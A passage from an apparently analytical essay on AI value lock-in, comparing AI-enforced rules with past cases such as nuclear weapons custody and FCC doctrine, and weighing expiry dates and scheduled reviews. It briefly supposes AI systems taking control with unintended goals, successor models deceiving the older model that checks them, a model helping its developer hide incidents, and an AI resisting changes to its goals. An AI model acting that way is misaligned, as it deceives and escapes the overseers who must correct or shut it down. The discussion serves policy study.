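Such an institution could still fall to a rebellion or an invasion. But according to the 2022 paper, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up together and gave it the means to defend itself.

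In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill worries more about value lock-in than about particular laws. Lock-in happens when the values that govern a society or its AI systems become fixed, possibly for a very long time. He compares society to molten glass, which can take many shapes until it cools. His example is ancient China, where many schools of philosophy once competed. By the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, ideas had become much harder to change.

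MacAskill's 2025 essay adds other ways for values to last. A ruler who could live indefinitely, or copy his mind into a computer, would never have to hand over power. People could choose the values of the next generation, which MacAskill expects to be mostly digital. They might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could change a belief. And once society had discovered nearly every possible technology, new inventions would no longer disrupt the established order.

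Rulers could secure lasting power in stages. Suppose a world government can probably hold on for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how the risk of losing power changes over time. With a constant risk of 1 percent a year, a government would have about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. With a 10 percent risk in each stage, however long the stage is, it would have a 35 percent chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years. If the risk started at 10 percent and halved with each stage, the government would have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power. The argument therefore requires both durable machines and a yearly risk that keeps falling.

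MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future could be.

### What turnover did in the older cases

Many of the changes in the older cases came after new officials took office. Eisenhower gave the armed forces far more nuclear weapons than Truman had. Reagan's appointees dropped the Fairness Doctrine, and the FCC moved internet access between legal categories as control of the commission changed. Lewis found the same tendency in his larger sample of federal agencies.

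An AGI that kept to its original instructions would remove this source of change wherever it replaced officials and judges. It would be most effective at preventing conversion, in which officials put an unchanged rule to a new use. The FCC, for example, cited the "public interest" both when it adopted the Fairness Doctrine in 1949 and when it abolished it. If engineers had restored an AI regulator to its 1949 state every year, it would presumably have kept the doctrine.

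Rules enforced by AI could still lose their effect as circumstances change. An AI system that faithfully enforced the 39 percent cap on television ownership would have kept doing so as viewers moved to streaming, and the cap would have mattered less each year. The system could have prevented this only if its instructions let it follow the cap's purpose instead of the number.

Change also came from officials who reversed their own positions. Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of atomic bombs in 1948 but gave them nine in 1951. Justice Thomas wrote the *Brand X* opinion and disowned it fifteen years later. An AGI could also learn from experience, but the design in the 2022 paper is meant to let it revise its beliefs about facts while keeping its goals.

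The economist Robin Hanson doubts that this would work. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of the 2022 book, he points out that cities, firms and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can in principle last for ever, but in practice it "consistently rots". MacAskill's answer is to keep a stored copy of the original AI, which no city or firm has ever had of itself. That would help, but the old model might have to check successors far more capable than itself, which might easily deceive it.

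Designed values would also make lock-in harder to recognise. In the older cases, the best evidence of lock-in was that people had tried and failed to change a rule. MacAskill expects that the population of a dictatorship after AGI would probably support it, because someone would have designed them to. Nobody would try to change anything, so the regime would look as uncontested as a popular law. MacAskill prefers the 2022 paper's definition of lock-in, a large fall in uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out. That definition also covers rulers who could change course but never will.

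### Why AI choices might be short-lived

Companies replace their leading models within months, and they also revise the documents that describe how a model should behave. Anthropic trained models on a written charter of principles in 2022 and published a new constitution in 2026, according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026).

But a company can release a new model without making new choices about how it should behave. Engineers may train it on the same document as its predecessor, or on text that its predecessor wrote. The FCC has had dozens of commissioners under one undefined standard, and a company's instructions could likewise last through dozens of models if nobody reconsidered them.

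Training also does not reliably give a model the values its developers specify, and they can't yet be sure whether it has. This is a serious problem for the 2022 argument, which depends on a system pursuing a chosen goal for a very long time. Researchers may solve the problem later, perhaps with help from AI. Until then, unreliable training makes the values people choose less likely to last, but people might still be unable to correct a mistake. If an AI system with unintended goals took control, MacAskill thinks it would probably build a civilisation of its own.

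Competition is a better reason for doubt. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, argues that the political condition in the 2022 paper amounts to near world peace, and he thinks that is utopian. He also criticizes MacAskill for paying too little attention to the institutions that keep societies diverse, and for treating technology as if it naturally made values more uniform. He notes that writing led to an explosion of different ideas.

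MacAskill's later essay relies less on agreement between the great powers. He expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead, because AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Even without a dominant power, a government could lock in its values within its own borders and keep them if defence became much easier than attack. Two rivals could also sign a binding treaty that AI systems enforced on both sides. Each route needs a further assumption. The treaty, for example, would work only if inspectors could read an AI system's goals from its weights, the numbers that make up the model, which MacAskill relies on future research to make possible.

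Competition may not keep values diverse. Hanson thinks a long contest between many powers could eventually favour one set of values, though he expects this to take much longer than it would under a central authority. He therefore worries about MacAskill's suggestion that institutions should limit competition to protect open debate. An authority strong enough to do that might cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

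### Whether AI has to wait for institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. AI may find new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI spreads slowly in fields where mistakes are dangerous, sometimes decades behind the inventions.

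If society takes thirty years to reorganise around AI, AI rules will probably follow the older pattern rather than fall sooner. Americans would vote in at least seven presidential elections in that time, and officials could learn from experience, as they did with reactors and radio. But slow institutions might also leave a bad rule in place.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect much faster change. They estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows about 4.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year. Improvements made after the main training add roughly another factor of three, so the combined effect is equivalent to increasing computing power more than thirtyfold every year. They expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade once AI can do the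 work of human researchers.

Kapoor and colleagues have begun to test whether AI can do open-ended research on AI. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers, and the team plans to repeat the test with better models. A few rejected papers are weak evidence about what AI will do in five years, but the team is testing the right assumption.

The two sides agree that human institutions will not speed up much. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an American meeting on a Covid vaccine that took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator had to announce it fifteen days ahead. The two sides disagree about whether AI's effects have to wait for such meetings. A regulator can keep a drug off the market until it finishes its review, but it has no such control over a foreign government building a weapon or a company using its own AI to design the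 next model. Slow institutions are therefore more reassuring about medicine than about the developments that worry MacAskill most.

### Rules about AI and values in AI

A law can require AI developers to report dangerous incidents, but whether a model would help its developer hide one depends on the values the model has learned. If Congress repealed the law, the model would behave as before until someone retrained or withdrew it.

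| Choice | Who can change it | Are the older cases evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| A law about AI that people enforce | Legislators, officials and judges | Yes |
| A company's written instructions for its models | The company | Partly: agencies also revise their own policies |
| Values that a model has learned | Engineers, if they notice the problem and still control the model | Hardly at all |
| A law that AI systems enforce | Whoever controls the systems | Only on how people write and amend the law |

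Most AI rules so far belong in the first row, where the older cases are directly relevant. Those cases are of little use for the third row because an AI system, unlike a statute, might itself resist attempts to change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues describe the fourth row. A country could reach that situation gradually, by giving AI systems more and more of the work of police, soldiers and judges, without ever voting on whether its constitution should last forever.

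Developers can affect how well a model's values cope with change. Anthropic's 2026 constitution contrasts fixed rules, which are predictable but can fail in unforeseen situations, with judgment, which can adapt. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* suggests that a model that relies on judgment should in principle cope better with new circumstances. But the model learned that judgment in training, so it may handle a new kind of fraud sensibly and still hold the moral views of the year it was trained.

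### Twenty years of decisions in two

The United States moved its nuclear weapons from civilian to military custody between 1947 and 1967. In that time it had four presidents, five presidential elections and ten congressional elections. Presidents made about ten important decisions on custody, or about one every two years.

If the key choices about AI were instead made over two years, Americans would have to elect a president about every five months and a Congress every ten weeks to have as many elections. A two-year period actually contains one congressional election and has an even chance of containing a presidential one.

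Officials could more easily match the number of decisions, by reviewing a choice every ten weeks. But a review gives them a real chance to correct mistakes only if they have learned something since the last one and can still change course. It also helps if some reviewers have no need to defend the original decision. Reviewers might learn enough in ten weeks, since millions of people can try a new model within days and testers can run it thousands of times. Keeping the reviews independent would be harder, because the same president would probably oversee most or all of them.

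Officials would also have less time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They quote his brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations and believed that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been much riskier. AI advisers might partly compensate for the lost time if officials trusted them, but officials would then depend on the technology they were trying to govern.

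Calling the changes in custody of the bombs "corrections" is also generous. Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, wanted civilians to keep the bombs and would have seen most of the later decisions as the loss of a safeguard. Having more chances to revise a rule makes it easier to fix mistakes, but also easier to abandon protections worth keeping.

### Keeping choices open to revision

MacAskill would rather remove the risk of value lock-in than try to lock in good values, according to a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023). In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he proposes that major new laws and institutions should end unless legislators reauthorise them. The deadline might come after twenty years, or after AI systems had performed a certain amount of computation, so that it would come sooner if AI developed faster. Thomas Jefferson similarly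 thought that every law should expire after nineteen years.

MacAskill's model for a temporary institution is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join an American-led project because the first terms were temporary.

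Other proposals rely on scheduled review. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for a conference every three years and warns that even this may be too slow. A technical body could update definitions between conferences, subject to a veto. The draft's commentary notes that governments have never used the Outer Space Treaty's amendment clause and have negotiated new treaties instead. This layering suggests that allowing governments to amend a treaty is not enough to make them do it.

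Specific events could also trigger a review. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) borrows from aviation, where engineers must requalify a software tool after certain changes. It proposes that every AI governance document should state which events end its validity, when it expires even if none of them happen, and who must start the review. It finds that no current document does all three, so people treat these documents as permanent by default.

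Vague wording is another way to keep a rule flexible. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends open-ended standards over detailed rules because they let regulators respond to developments nobody foresaw. The public-interest standard let the FCC do this, but in 2026 it also let the commission's chairman threaten stations over their news coverage. *Living constitutions* (2026) addresses part of this problem for the documents that guide AI models. It argues that developers should publish every change and give a source for every statement, because a constitution that changes without accountability is unstable.

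All these measures can also let safeguards lapse. Even a popular safeguard with a 95 percent chance of renewal at each review has only about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten reviews. The safeguards most likely to lapse are probably those that protect future accident victims, who have no lobby like the nuclear industry's.

Expiry dates also make promises less valuable. MacAskill suggests that China might let the United States lead the development of superintelligence in return for a credible promise to share power and benefits afterwards. China would have little reason to accept a promise that lapsed after two years. As a treaty neared its end, each side might also prepare to break away before the other did.

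In his 2022 book, MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox": people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. A partial solution is to put expiry dates on grants of power and leave limits on power in force until somebody repeals them. For example, an AI system's authority to command weapons could lapse each year unless the legislature renewed it, while the rule that officials must be able to shut the system down would have no end date. Expiry dates would help only if people could still withdraw the authority when those dates arrived.

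A yearly renewal can become a formality. In 1946, Congress required the president to consent each year to the making of nuclear weapons, but the stockpile still grew to tens of thousands.
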